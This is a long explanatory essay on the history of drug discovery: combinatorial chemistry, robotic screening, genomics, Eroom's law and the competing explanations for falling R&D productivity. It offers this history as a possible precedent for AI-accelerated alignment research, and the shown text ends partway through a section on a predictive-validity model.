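# High-throughput screening and Eroom's law as a precedent for AI-accelerated alignment research

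## How drugs are discovered and which steps became faster

Drug discovery is the search for substances that treat a disease and are safe enough to give to people. Between about 1980 and 2010, several steps in that search became far cheaper and faster. Chemists learned to make compounds by the hundred thousand, robots took over much of the testing, and machines read DNA far faster than a generation earlier. Yet Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, estimate that the research cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, a trend called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after the law about the steady growth of computing power). They add that drug candidates now fail in human trials more often than they did in the 1970s. They argue that either other things got harder fast enough to offset these efficiency gains, or some of the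 gains were never real.

This history is relevant to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI research agents, which plan and run research steps with tools over many actions, could make the steps of alignment research much cheaper too. If cheaper steps did so little to increase the supply of new drugs, they might also do little for alignment. Nobody appears to have published this comparison in full, and it could fail at several points, starting with which steps of drug research became faster.

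### From a disease to an approved drug

Suppose a company set out to find the first drug for stomach ulcers. Acid makes ulcers worse. Histamine, a chemical messenger, prompts the stomach to secrete acid by attaching to the H2 receptor, a protein on the surface of certain cells. The company might pick that receptor as its *target*, the molecule in the body that it wants a drug to act on. According to *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011), the evidence for a target can take many years to build up, and the idea may come from a university or hospital as easily as from a company.

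Next the company needs an *assay*, a laboratory test that gives each candidate compound a score. Here the score could be how well a compound keeps a radioactively labelled molecule off the receptor. The company runs its collection of compounds (its *library*) through the assay, and the ones that score well are *hits*. A hit is rarely a drug, because it may bind the receptor weakly or the liver may destroy it within minutes. Bruce Koch, who headed screening at Roche's laboratory in Palo Alto, told the trade journalist McGee that he saw screening as a way to find "weak starting points that medicinal chemists can then evolve". The chemists repeatedly make variants of the hit, test them, and use the scores to design the next batch. The industry calls this the *design-make-test loop*. A hit good enough to develop further is a *lead*.

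Researchers test improved leads in animals to see whether the compound cuts acid secretion, how long it stays in the blood and what harm it does. They then run trials in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials test for the first signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III trials test efficacy in large groups. If the results hold up, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, for approval. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes 12 to 15 years and costs more than $1 billion.

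Most candidates drop out during the process, a loss called *attrition*. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a small biotechnology company, said in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that around 90% of projects fail in people, although presumably nearly all of them had worked in mice and cell cultures. Late failures cost more than early ones. Scannell and Bosley write that the cost per surviving candidate rises through the process and that failures account for the largest part of the total cost.

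The techniques that got faster are all used in the early stages, before any person takes the drug. Making screening free would have saved only the cost of screening. The cost of a new drug could have fallen by a large factor only if the faster techniques had also produced better candidates for clinical trials.

### Making compounds: split and pool

Chemists traditionally made compounds one at a time. *Combinatorial chemistry* is the making of many at once, by joining sets of building blocks in all combinations. The Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka set out a way to do this in a document that he had notarised in 1982, and he describes it again in *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA‐encoding* (Furka, 2021). The chemist starts with a large number of tiny solid beads and repeats three operations:

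1. Split the beads into equal portions.
2. Attach a different building block to each portion.
3. Pool all the portions and mix them thoroughly.

With 20 building blocks, such as the 20 amino acids that make up most proteins, the first round produces 20 kinds of bead. The chemist then mixes the beads and splits them again, so that every new portion contains all 20 kinds. Each portion gets a different second block, which makes 20 × 20 = 400 compounds. A third round makes 8,000 and a fourth makes 160,000. The four rounds take 80 reactions, 20 per round. Making the same 160,000 compounds separately, at four reactions each, would take 640,000 reactions.

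The number of compounds grows with the size of the sets. Three rounds with 1,000 building blocks each produce a billion compounds from 3,000 reactions. Furka compares methods by the number of compounds they produce per reaction, which is one or less in conventional synthesis, around a hundred when chemists run many separate reactions in parallel, and around a million or more with his method.

Each bead is in only one portion per round, so it ends up carrying many copies of a single compound, but nobody knows which one. Furka compares finding the active compound to finding a needle in a haystack, and he counts this among the reasons the method did not produce as many new drugs as people expected. Researchers later made the compounds identifiable by attaching a short piece of DNA along with each building block. The version now in wide use has no beads. Researchers mix the whole library with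 the target protein, wash away whatever does not stick, and sequence the DNA tags of what remains. Furka mentions one screen of four billion compounds that needed only ten micrograms of the protein.

Furka also cites an estimate that making and screening a million compounds conventionally costs roughly $1,100 per compound, against about $0.0002 in a DNA-tagged library. The ratio deserves some caution because the second figure covers only materials and Furka invented the method. The tags also restrict which compounds can be made and tested, since many chemical reactions would damage the DNA and the tag covers part of the compound's surface. The screen finds compounds that stick to a protein, but these don't necessarily block what the protein does in the body.

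### Testing compounds: high-throughput screening

*High-throughput screening*, or HTS, is the automated testing of very large numbers of compounds in one assay. Each small well in a plastic plate holds a miniature copy of the same experiment. Plates originally had 96 wells, and later 384 or 1,536. A robot adds the target protein, the reagents and one compound to each well, and a detector then measures colour, glow or radioactivity. Much of the labour comes earlier. *Adaptation of High-Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* lists the preparatory steps: identifying a target, preparing reagents, managing the stock of compounds and developing the assay.

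*Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (Pereira and Williams, 2007) is an insider account of screening at Pfizer's laboratories in Groton, Connecticut. In 1986 the group there adapted its system for screening natural products by replacing the fermentation broths with solutions of synthetic compounds. The group screened 800 compounds a week at first and 7,200 by 1989. By 1992 the screens supplied the starting hits for about 40% of the company's discovery projects. Other firms adopted high-throughput screening more slowly. Scrip, a trade publication, reports that few companies in the late 1980s tested more than 10,000 compounds against a target, and that OSI, an early specialist in robotic screening, needed several years to get its machines running reliably.

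According to *Patient-derived stem cells*, a review of methods for brain diseases, drug companies wanted to test all of the roughly 100 million theoretical compounds against every human target. With about 20,000 human genes, that would require something like a trillion assays, which would take more than two million years at 7,200 tests a week.

A screen also needs a threshold that separates hits from the rest, and higher throughput allows a stricter one. Scannell and Bosley calculate that if scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.32 standard deviations above the average lets through one compound in a hundred, and a threshold of 3.09 lets through one in a thousand. With the stricter threshold, a week's work at Pfizer in 1989 would have produced about seven hits even if no compound had any effect and the scores varied only through measurement error. Laboratories therefore confirm their hits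 by testing the compound again from a fresh sample, trying it at several concentrations to see whether the effect grows with the dose, and running a second assay that works on a different principle, in case the compound glows by itself or otherwise interferes with the detector. Pfizer ran its first screens in triplicate. Repetition reduces random error, but it can't correct an assay that measures the wrong thing. Such an assay has low *predictive validity*, meaning that its ranking of compounds matches poorly with their ranking on the outcome that matters.

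Some tests stayed slow for longer. Pereira and Williams report that in 1996 Pfizer was testing just 90 compounds a week for how they hold up in liver extracts and blood serum and how much they bind to other proteins. Seven years earlier, the company had been screening compounds at 80 times that rate. Also in 1996, a contributor to a laboratory automation conference observed that making compounds had historically been the slow step, but that testing them now was. According to the summary in *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, biologists had designed their assays to understand a protein, with little thought for speed or the price of reagents, which are the priorities in a high-throughput assay.

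### Finding targets: genomics

*Genomics*, the study of an organism's whole set of genes, changed the start of the process. Most genes carry the instructions for a protein, so a list of genes is roughly a list of possible targets. Software picks out the genes in a raw DNA sequence and compares each with genes whose proteins biologists already know. A new gene that resembles the gene for a known receptor or enzyme is immediately interesting, because existing drugs act on many proteins of those kinds. Researchers can then insert the gene into cultured cells, which produce the protein in quantity, and put the protein into the wells of a screening plate. They can also compare the DNA of people with and without a disease, since a variant that is more common among patients may point to a gene involved in the illness.

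The first of these routes can give a company a protein to screen against before anyone has shown that blocking it would help a patient.

### What the throughput figures measure

The usual numbers for these gains come from the 2012 review in which Scannell and colleagues named Eroom's law, and Scannell and Bosley repeat them. Through the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry raised the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year by "perhaps 800 times". DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the first genome sequences of the 1970s. The cost of testing a compound library against a protein target has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Pfizer was already using robots by then, so this figure excludes any earlier savings from replacing testing by hand. Calculating a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography, the standard method, takes at least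 a thousand times fewer hours of human work than it did fifty years earlier.

Multiplying these numbers together would be a mistake because they cover different periods and use different units. Making 800 times as many compounds also helps little if laboratories can test only ten times as many. None of the numbers includes results from patients.

### From guinea-pig hearts to single proteins

Plates and robots work well for testing compounds on a purified protein. Earlier researchers mostly tested compounds on living tissue or whole animals, and the Scottish pharmacologist James Black found two major classes of drug that way. He shared the 1988 Nobel Prize, and in his lecture, *Drugs from Emasculated Hormones* (Black, 1988), he recalled joining Imperial Chemical Industries thirty years earlier with a clear project he had been thinking about for several years.

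The project aimed to block the action of adrenaline on the heart. Aronson (2020) recounts in *When I Use a Word . . . Nobel prizes in pharmacology* that Irwin Slater of Eli Lilly had found a compound in 1957 that blocked adrenaline's receptors. Black looked for others by modifying isoprenaline, a substance that stimulates those receptors. He first found pronethalol, but it had adverse effects, so he went on to develop propranolol, a beta-blocker. As Scannell remembers it, the compounds were tested on a piece of beating guinea-pig heart. Nobody knew at the time what a receptor was made of. Pharmacologists inferred that receptors existed, and that there were several types, from the way related compounds acted on different tissues.

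Black's second class of drug came from a similar process. In the 1940s, Bernard Halpern had shown that existing antihistamines protected guinea pigs from some of histamine's harmful effects, but that the animals still died of perforated stomachs. Histamine was evidently also acting through something those drugs did not block. Black's work on this second receptor, H2, led in the 1970s to the ulcer drug cimetidine. Scannell told Lubroth that, according to Brian Warrington, a chemist on the project, the team improved some of its compounds by testing them in live animals. This let the team measure acid secretion, side effects and what happened to the drug in the body at the same time. Each cycle was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but Scannell calls it "remarkably informative".

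By the 1980s and 1990s, "target" meant a single protein, the product of a single gene. The new routine was to find the compounds that bound the protein most strongly, run some cheap test-tube checks, and leave the more complicated biology for later. In Scannell's account, this produced compounds that chemists had tuned for potency but that were bad in most other respects, and realistic tests exposed the faults too late to fix them. Researchers could not have used this routine to find a drug like metformin, the diabetes medicine, whose mechanism is still disputed.

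Companies nevertheless had good reasons to change. Ratti and Trist (2001) list the weaknesses of the older approach. Laboratories had too few compounds of sufficiently varied structure. Absorption, metabolism and passage into the brain strongly affected which compounds looked active in an animal. When a compound worked, researchers often could not explain how. The second weakness comes from the same property of animal tests that Scannell admires, which is that a molecule must meet several requirements at once to show activity. A molecule that fits its receptor perfectly but never leaves the gut appears inactive, so the team loses a promising starting point.

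Black's projects are among the most successful in the history of pharmacology, so the contrast is weak evidence of how well the older method worked on average. Scannell hedges the details with "I think" and "I recall", and he accepts that the single-protein approach may well be right for viral infections and single-gene diseases. Testing 160,000 compounds on guinea-pig hearts would also probably be impractical.

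### Execution and judgment

*Execution* means carrying out research steps that someone has already specified. *Judgment* means choosing the problem, choosing which test to trust, and deciding what to continue or stop. Black's work shows that these are three separate decisions, although people often speak of judgment as one skill.

One is *target choice*, which in drug research means deciding which disease and which molecule to work on. Black could not be sure beforehand that the H2 receptor, a receptor for histamine, was the right target. In a recorded interview for Web of Stories, he explained that gastrin was the main natural stimulant of acid secretion. If gastrin did not act through histamine, a drug that blocked histamine's receptor would not stop the acid. He went ahead because the experiment ought to give an answer. If he had chosen the wrong target, even ten thousand excellent H2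 blockers would not have helped an ulcer patient.

A team can choose the right target and still choose the wrong test. A binding assay ranks compounds by how tightly they bind to the receptor. A test on a strip of heart muscle ranks them by their effect on beating tissue, and a test in a live animal also reflects absorption and side effects. Each test could rank the same hundred compounds differently. Convenience influences the choice. Scannell says that some of the first companies to combine computing with drug discovery picked assays that gave easy, engineering-friendly data and paid too little attention to whether the assays captured what matters in a sick person.

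Drug developers also have to decide when to stop work on a compound. Black's team gave up pronethalol for propranolol even though pronethalol blocked the receptor. In a large company, a committee with many projects to review and little time for each often makes these decisions. A friend of Scannell's was due to present complicated maps of biological pathways to one such committee, and was told that it would never approve the project unless the maps were reduced to three or four boxes and a couple of arrows.

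Researchers cannot tell from a Phase II failure alone which of these decisions was wrong. The target may have had nothing to do with the disease, the assay may have favoured a compound that never reached the right tissue, or the team may have carried on despite warning signs in the animal data.

Split-and-pool synthesis and robotic screening are clearly execution, since a machine can do the work once somebody has chosen the building blocks, the protein and the threshold. Sequencing is a less clear case. Reading DNA is also execution, but it produced a list of some 20,000 genes, and somebody then had to decide which of them were worth years of work.

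## New drugs per research dollar since 1950, and the explanations offered

A crude measure of drug research productivity is the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in a year, divided by what companies spent on research and development (R&D). Jack Scannell and three co-authors traced this ratio back to 1950 in their 2012 review, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They reported that new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars had halved roughly every nine years, falling about 80-fold in total.

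### Building the ratio

The numerator is the number of new drugs from all developers, using the definition in Munos (2009). That definition includes new molecular entities (broadly, drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before) and new biologics, meaning therapeutic proteins. It excludes products such as imaging agents, and a new tablet form of an old medicine does not count. The denominator is the inflation-adjusted research spending of the members of PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug companies in the United States.

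Until about 2010, drug companies kept producing about as many new drugs each year while spending vastly more on research. Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a chapter for the OECD, that approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year over that period. To illustrate with round numbers, if the FDA approved 25 drugs every year while annual spending rose from 0.5 billion to 40 billion constant dollars, the ratio would fall from 50 drugs per billion dollars to about 0.6, an 80-fold drop.

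The ratio of new drugs to research spending is an average, so it can fall even when every laboratory method works as well as it used to. If the number of good opportunities each year is roughly fixed, doubling spending will halve the ratio.

The two headline figures are consistent. An 80-fold fall over 60 years is 6.3 halvings, or one every 9.5 years. Halving exactly every nine years would give a fall of about 100-fold, the figure Scannell uses in the OECD chapter. Either way, the inflation-adjusted research cost of a new drug grew by 7 or 8% a year for 60 years.

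### Gaps in the data

The ratio counts approvals from every developer but only the spending of PhRMA members, which excludes universities and government laboratories. The 2012 authors estimated that total industry spending since 2004 was 30 to 40% higher than the members' total. If the members' figure was complete in 1950 but left out that much spending by 2010, the number of drugs per dollar fell closer to 110-fold than 80-fold, which adds about half of one halving to the decline.

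Outsiders also have trouble checking what a drug costs to develop. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* describes two estimates. Wouters and colleagues used only public information and found financial details for 63 of 355 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. They estimated a mean cost of about $1.3 billion per new drug. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies and estimated about $2.8 billion. A twofold difference matters little when measuring an 80-fold change, but it matters a good deal for the much smaller changes since 2010.

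Companies spend money on a drug for many years before it reaches the market, so dividing this year's approvals by this year's spending compares finished drugs with the cost of unfinished ones. Because spending was growing, this makes each year's ratio look worse than it should, but it has little effect on the trend. If spending grows at a steady 7.5% a year, using the figure from five years earlier multiplies every point on the graph by about 1.4 and leaves the halving time unchanged. The 2012 paper includes a version of its graph with a five-year delay, which shows much the same pattern.

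Counting every drug equally is harder to defend. Scannell points out that most new drugs offer small clinical gains while a few transform medicine, so averages and trends can mislead. His example of a transformative product is the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, but the FDA's yearly list of novel drugs excludes vaccines. Approval also means more than it did before 1962, when a company had to show the FDA that its drug was safe but not that it worked. Some of the extra money spent since then has bought better evidence about each drug, which the ratio doesn't measure.

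A measure such as years of healthy life gained per dollar would avoid this problem, but nobody can calculate it with any precision. Doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a new drug, and surgery and diagnosis change in the meantime.

### The fall began before the screening robots

Scannell and his colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell at a fairly similar rate in each ten-year period. At a constant rate, it would have fallen about 14-fold by 1986, when Pfizer began screening synthetic compounds, and roughly another sixfold by 2010. People in the field had noticed the decline by 1980, when *Nature* published an article by Steward and Wibberley, cited by Scannell, titled "Drug innovation: What's slowing it down?"

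The decline therefore began before companies adopted high-throughput screening, and it continued afterward, so screening cannot have caused the whole decline, although some accounts imply that it did. Screening may have helped a little, if other costs rose quickly enough to hide the benefit. It may also have made things worse after 1990, if the older causes of decline had weakened by then.

The long delay before approval also limits what the series can show about screening. If development takes 12 to 15 years, drugs that began as hits in Pfizer's screens of 1992 would have reached the market between about 2004 and 2007, and those from slower companies even later. The series stops in 2010, so it includes only a few years of drugs discovered when screening was routine.

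The number of new drugs per research dollar rose for a while in the 1990s. "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) attributes this to two events. The first was a 1992 act of Congress that let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and clear a backlog, which moved approvals from one year to another without making research more productive. The second was the arrival of a cluster of HIV drugs at around the same time, after patients and activists had pressed for faster access. According to Scannell's OECD chapter, by 1997 some writers were celebrating the progress against AIDS as the return of a golden age. The ratio then began falling again.

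The number of drugs per dollar after 2000 shows no lasting reversal of the trend, although the essay *Cancer medicines* says that drugs aimed at specific molecules in cancer cells "dramatically reversed" it in the 1990s. Those drugs did change the commercial standing of cancer research, which the essay describes as a former backwater that became the saviour of the industry.

### Better than the Beatles

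An explanation has to account for both the size and the steadiness of the fall. "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) proposes four main causes. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new pop song would be hard to sell if it had to be better than the Beatles, if all the Beatles' records were free, and if nobody ever got bored of them. Drug companies are in a similar position because old drugs keep working after their patents expire. A company that started the ulcer project today would have to compete with cheap copies of cimetidine and of the better drugs that followed it.

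Trial sizes illustrate how this raises costs. Suppose ulcers heal in 40% of patients on a placebo and 80% of those on a new drug. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 20 patients in each group to detect the difference. Once that drug is widely available, a company with a drug that heals 85% needs about 900 patients in each group to show that its drug is better. Halving the difference between two treatments roughly quadruples the number of patients required. The FDA may still accept a comparison with a placebo, but doctors and insurers will want a reason to pay for the newer drug.

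Good evidence shows that cheap drugs have accumulated. In the OECD chapter, Scannell reports that generics (unbranded copies of drugs whose patents have expired) made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%, often at around a tenth of the original price. Chemists had discovered nearly all of today's antibiotics by 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. He now calls this accumulation arguably the most important reason for the decline, because it pushes research towards the diseases where drug discovery has done worst, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and some cancers that have spread.

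The timing fits this explanation less well. By Scannell's account, health systems have insisted on trying the generic first only since the 1980s, but the number of new drugs per research dollar was already falling at a similar rate in the 1950s and 1960s. Good drugs still under patent would also have raised the standard for new ones in those decades, though without the same pressure on price.

### The cautious regulator

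In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug works. "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) argued that each later drug scandal led to stricter requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed.

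The HIV drugs of the 1990s are some evidence for this, since approvals came quickly when political pressure favoured speed. But HIV was also unusually well suited to drug research. A virus has proteins that human cells lack, and the amount of virus in the blood shows within weeks whether a drug is working, so some of those drugs would have come quickly under strict rules too.

Caution after thalidomide can't explain the fall before 1962. Stricter regulation also isn't waste. Scannell told Lubroth that he would now give this cause another name because the regulator "probably reflects wider social expectations", and that most people would not want to return to the way doctors treated patients in 1950. In the OECD chapter, he suggests that using patients as "experimental material" may have been extremely productive but says it would horrify people today.

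The FDA has also loosened some requirements since the review came out. Its "breakthrough therapy" designation speeds up the process for drugs with outstanding early results. According to Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier*, the agency granted 33% of requests for this status in 2013–2015 and 44% in 2016–2018. RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 went through one of the faster pathways. The ratio stopped falling at about the time these changes began. This is consistent with regulation having been part of the problem, although several other things changed in the same years.

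### Throwing money at it

The third proposed cause is companies' habit of adding people and money when research runs into problems. They could afford to do this for decades. Scannell estimates that returns on drug research were well above normal from at least the 1960s until around 2000, because profits grew fast enough to cover the rising costs. In the early 1960s, the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, but research spending is now larger.

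Executives had reason to keep spending even when the average project was poor, because a few very big drugs earn a disproportionate share of the profits and a single success can pay for many failures. *Cancer medicines* quotes Scannell as saying in 2020 that while a few companies are winning, "it's very hard for other people to walk away from the game". He describes cancer research in similar terms. As of 2018, around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, based on cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. He suspects that the average returns are low, but admits that he has not seen a proper analysis.

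If this habit was an important cause, spending should have slowed when returns fell after 2000. Scannell thinks the tendency "has probably changed a bit" since then. The evidence for the habit is indirect, because spending could rise without a rise in approvals either if managers were careless or if the work had become more expensive. If companies had cut their budgets, they might have produced proportionally fewer drugs. Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing how many drugs the last billion dollars added, but the ratio of drugs to spending gives only the average.

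### Basic research and brute force

The remaining proposed cause is the "basic research–brute force" bias, a tendency to overestimate how much knowledge of molecules, combined with the screening of large libraries, raises the odds that a compound will be safe and effective in people. A company with this bias moves money towards the steps that have become faster and away from slower tests of what a compound does in a living body.

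The main evidence is failure rates. In Lubroth's summary of the argument, the share of drugs that succeeded in clinical trials stayed flat for fifty years while the tools improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley report that it fell. If screening and genomics had produced much better candidates, more of them should have succeeded in trials. The comparison is not entirely fair, because companies moved to harder diseases over the same period, and a better candidate for Alzheimer's disease may still fail more often than a mediocre one for high blood pressure.

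Rising standards and growing budgets push costs up directly. The bias towards overrated techniques does so only if companies pay for those techniques without getting more drugs, or if the techniques displace something that worked better. Otherwise the techniques fail to help, and the decline continues for other reasons. Scannell now emphasises the displacement. He still considers the original category broadly correct but would describe its contents in terms of the falling predictive validity of the tests that companies rely on. The bias is also the only one of the four causes that depends on particular laboratory techniques. Molecular biology and large screens did not dominate the industry until late in the period, so they can't explain much of what happened in the 1950s.

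### Low-hanging fruit and harder diseases

The most familiar explanation, the "low-hanging fruit" argument, is missing from the list. According to this argument, researchers found the easy drugs first and now have to look for difficult ones. The Beatles problem is similar, except that the remaining drugs may be no harder to find but are worth less because the existing ones are still available.

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues thought that the depletion of low-hanging fruit mattered less than their four causes. In the OECD chapter, Scannell argues that researchers are clearly not running out of compounds, since the number they could make is practically infinite, and that many possible targets remain unexploited. He also thinks it is still easy to come up with ideas for treating the remaining diseases but hard to find the few good ones.

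This only partly answers the objection. An untried target may be untried because it has nothing to do with any disease, so the number of untried targets is a poor guide to how many good ones are left. Scannell also accepts that the diseases still without good treatments may be "pharmacologically intractable", which is close to the low-hanging-fruit argument. He seems to disagree with that argument mainly about why companies ended up working on those diseases.

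Companies did move towards harder problems. A 2011 study by Pammolli and co-workers, summarised in the National Pharmaceutical Council's *The Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D*, used a database of projects on more than 28,000 compounds investigated since 1990. It found that as productivity declined, research became more concentrated in areas with a high risk of failure, where patients had no good treatment and nobody had yet exploited the biological mechanism. European research at first looked more productive than American research, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the riskier mix of projects in the United States. The council, which funded part of the work along with three drug companies, also blames insurers and public payers for discouraging drugs that resemble existing ones.

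A change in a company's mix of projects can lower its overall success rate even if the rate within each disease area stays the same. Suppose 20% of projects succeed in an easy disease area and 5% in a hard one. If a company moves from 70% easy projects to 30%, its overall success rate falls from 15.5% to 9.5%. Costs also change with the mix. In Wouters and colleagues' data, the median cost of a new drug ranged from about $0.8 billion in neurology to about $2.8 billion for drugs that treat cancer or act on the immune system.

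The 2011 study, however, covers only the last third of the decline, from 1990 to 2010, when the ratio fell by a factor of about four. It also found only an association, which fits the "better than the Beatles" problem and the low-hanging fruit argument equally well. The association would also fit a run of poor decisions by companies that passed over promising projects in the easier areas.

### How much of the fall comes from poor judgment?

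The causes differ in how far better decisions could have avoided them. The stock of cheap generics results from earlier success, and no research director could have removed it. A company can respond by choosing which disease to work on, but it cannot make competition weaker everywhere. Regulation depends on what risks society will accept. To the extent that the easier drugs were found first, the cause is biological.

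Throwing money at problems is partly a matter of judgment, because it includes continuing projects that someone should have stopped, and partly a reasonable bet on a rare and enormous prize. The basic research–brute force bias is plainly about judgment, since it concerns which tests researchers trusted and what they gave up to run more of them. This bias provides most of the support for a warning that faster execution doesn't make up for poor choices, so it matters how much of the decline the bias caused.

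Nobody appears to have estimated how much of the 80-fold fall each explanation accounts for. Scannell and his colleagues said in 2012 that they wanted to provoke a more systematic analysis, but in a later chapter he still complained that the literature lists many causes without sufficiently ranking them. Four independent causes that each tripled the cost of a drug would together raise it 81-fold, because their effects multiply. If the brute-force bias were one of those four, removing it completely would have cut the cost of discovering a drug in 2010 by two-thirds, to 27 times the 1950 level.

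The causes are probably linked. According to Scannell, successful drugs become cheap generics, which drive companies away from those diseases and toward ones with poor laboratory tests. A company might then seem to have chosen bad tests when in fact no good ones existed. Anyone dividing the blame would have to decide whether to attribute the resulting failures to the generics or to the tests.

### After 2010

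The fall stopped in about 2010. "Breaking Eroom's Law", a 2020 paper by Ringel, Scannell and co-authors, described the change. Scannell writes in the OECD chapter that the number of new drugs per research dollar rose modestly, and that each new drug had fewer eligible patients than before, partly because companies were paying more attention to rare diseases. Two drugs that each help 5,000 people count for twice as much in this ratio as one that helps ten million. The number of patients helped per research dollar could therefore have kept falling after the number of drugs per dollar stopped falling.

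Scannell has since become a little less sure of the trend. He told Lubroth that the ratio has "bumped around flat" since 2010 and has not started to rise. He also writes that yearly approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010. If both statements are right, real spending must have roughly doubled too.

*The endless frontier* examines failure rates and uses no spending data. Pammolli and colleagues followed 50,150 projects, each pairing one compound with one disease, that started in the United States, Europe or Japan. They counted a project as lost if it did not reach the next stage within four years. Projects that entered a stage between 2010 and 2013 were lost less often than those of the previous decade at every stage, although the improvement in Phase III was not statistically significant. Loss rates in clinical trials were still higher than in the 1990s.

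The improvement was uneven. For projects whose developer type the researchers could identify, the percentages lost at each stage were as follows.

| Developer and period | Preclinical | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical companies, 2000–2009 | 86.8 | 62.2 | 77.7 | 64.3 |
| Pharmaceutical companies, 2010–2013 | 85.2 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 66.4 |
| Biotechnology companies, 2000–2009 | 90.3 | 59.6 | 82.2 | 78.2 |
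| Biotechnology companies, 2010–2013 | 82.2 | 54.2 | 77.5 | 64.1 |

Biotechnology companies improved significantly at all four of these stages, while established pharmaceutical companies improved significantly at none. Cancer projects survived the early stages more often than before, but projects on the nervous system did worse in Phase III. None of the Alzheimer's projects in the comparison got through Phase III, and about half of them relied on the same hypothesis, that deposits of the protein amyloid cause the disease.

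A project counts as a failure in these results if it takes more than four years to finish a stage, so faster work looks like better science. Projects moved through Phase I more quickly in the later period, so some of the improvement there may come from speed alone. Phase III trials became longer, which would hide any improvement in quality.

Pammolli and colleagues suggest that companies had begun to use genetic evidence to check their targets and biological markers to select patients. Companies were also abandoning projects earlier: about 70% of those started between 2000 and 2009 ended in the year they entered preclinical research, a clear increase on the decade before. These changes would be improvements in judgment. The paper also mentions a rival idea, that genomics and related techniques needed a long time to produce results and were now starting to do so. On this view, the faster methods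 of the 1990s did work, but the 2012 review came too early to show it. The timing of the flattening roughly fits this explanation, but it also fits the move to rare diseases and the friendlier treatment from the FDA, and the approval counts can't separate these causes.

Recent counts are consistent with a doubling of approvals. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* gives totals of 50 in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, an average of about 48 a year. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* confirms the 2025 total. RAPS reports that half of the 2025 drugs were for rare diseases.

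The figures for 2026 look higher. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counts 26 novel approvals in the first half of the year, against 19 in the same months of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 new therapies in the third quarter. These add up to 48 in nine months, more than in all of 2025. But the lists may follow different rules. BioSpace's *Cancer, rare disease dominate FDA approvals in H1 2026* (2026) includes a gene therapy for deafness among the half-year's successes, while the FDA's list of novel drugs excludes gene therapies.

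The number of approvals over a few months also depends on how well the FDA is running, as it did in the 1990s. The agency has had layoffs and repeated changes of leadership since early 2025. Steven Grossman, a consultant on regulatory policy, told BioSpace that staff may have hurried to finish work in the first half of 2025, before conditions got worse, and that approvals in the first half of 2026 reflect the previous year's disorder. A high or low total for one year is weak evidence about research productivity, particularly without a matching figure for spending.

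Financial returns look worse than approvals. Scannell told Lubroth that returns on drug research started to tail off in 2000 and in recent years have probably been below the cost of capital, meaning investors could have expected to do better elsewhere at similar risk. He thinks returns may have risen a little in the last year or two, mainly because of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, a single class so profitable that it distorts the whole industry's figures.

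## Why a more accurate test can outweigh a faster one

Many laboratory tests became far cheaper while the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling. Less accurate tests could explain much of this decline only if a small loss of accuracy can cancel a very large gain in speed. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of drug research to find out whether it can.

### Scores and merit

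In the model, each candidate has two numbers. One is its test score, such as how tightly it binds a receptor. The other is its true merit, meaning how well it would do in patients, which nobody learns until late in development. The candidates can be compounds or proposed targets, and the test can be anything that ranks them, such as an assay, a mouse experiment or an experienced chemist's gut feeling.

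The model assumes that scores and merits are *jointly normal*. Each follows a bell curve, scaled for convenience to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single number, the correlation ρ (rho), describes how closely the two go together and is the model's measure of predictive validity. The test ranks the candidates perfectly when ρ is 1, while picking the highest scorer is no better than choosing at random when ρ is 0.

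The *decision threshold* is the score a candidate needs to move forward. A candidate counts as good if it meets a second threshold, the merit it needs to succeed. The *true positive rate* is the share of good candidates that pass the test, and the *false positive rate* is the share of bad candidates that pass. The *positive predictive value* is the share of passing candidates that are good. Companies care a great deal about this value because they pay for further tests and trials of whatever passes.

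A stricter threshold usually raises the positive predictive value, but fewer candidates pass it, so a company has to test more candidates. In the model, faster screening helps only by letting the company set a stricter threshold. A strict threshold also rejects many good candidates whose scores happened to be a little low.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of candidates and develops the one with the highest score. If score and merit are jointly normal, candidates with a given score have an average merit of ρ times that score. A candidate that scores 3 on a test with ρ = 0.3 therefore has an expected merit of only 0.9, because most of its high score comes from factors unrelated to its effect on patients.

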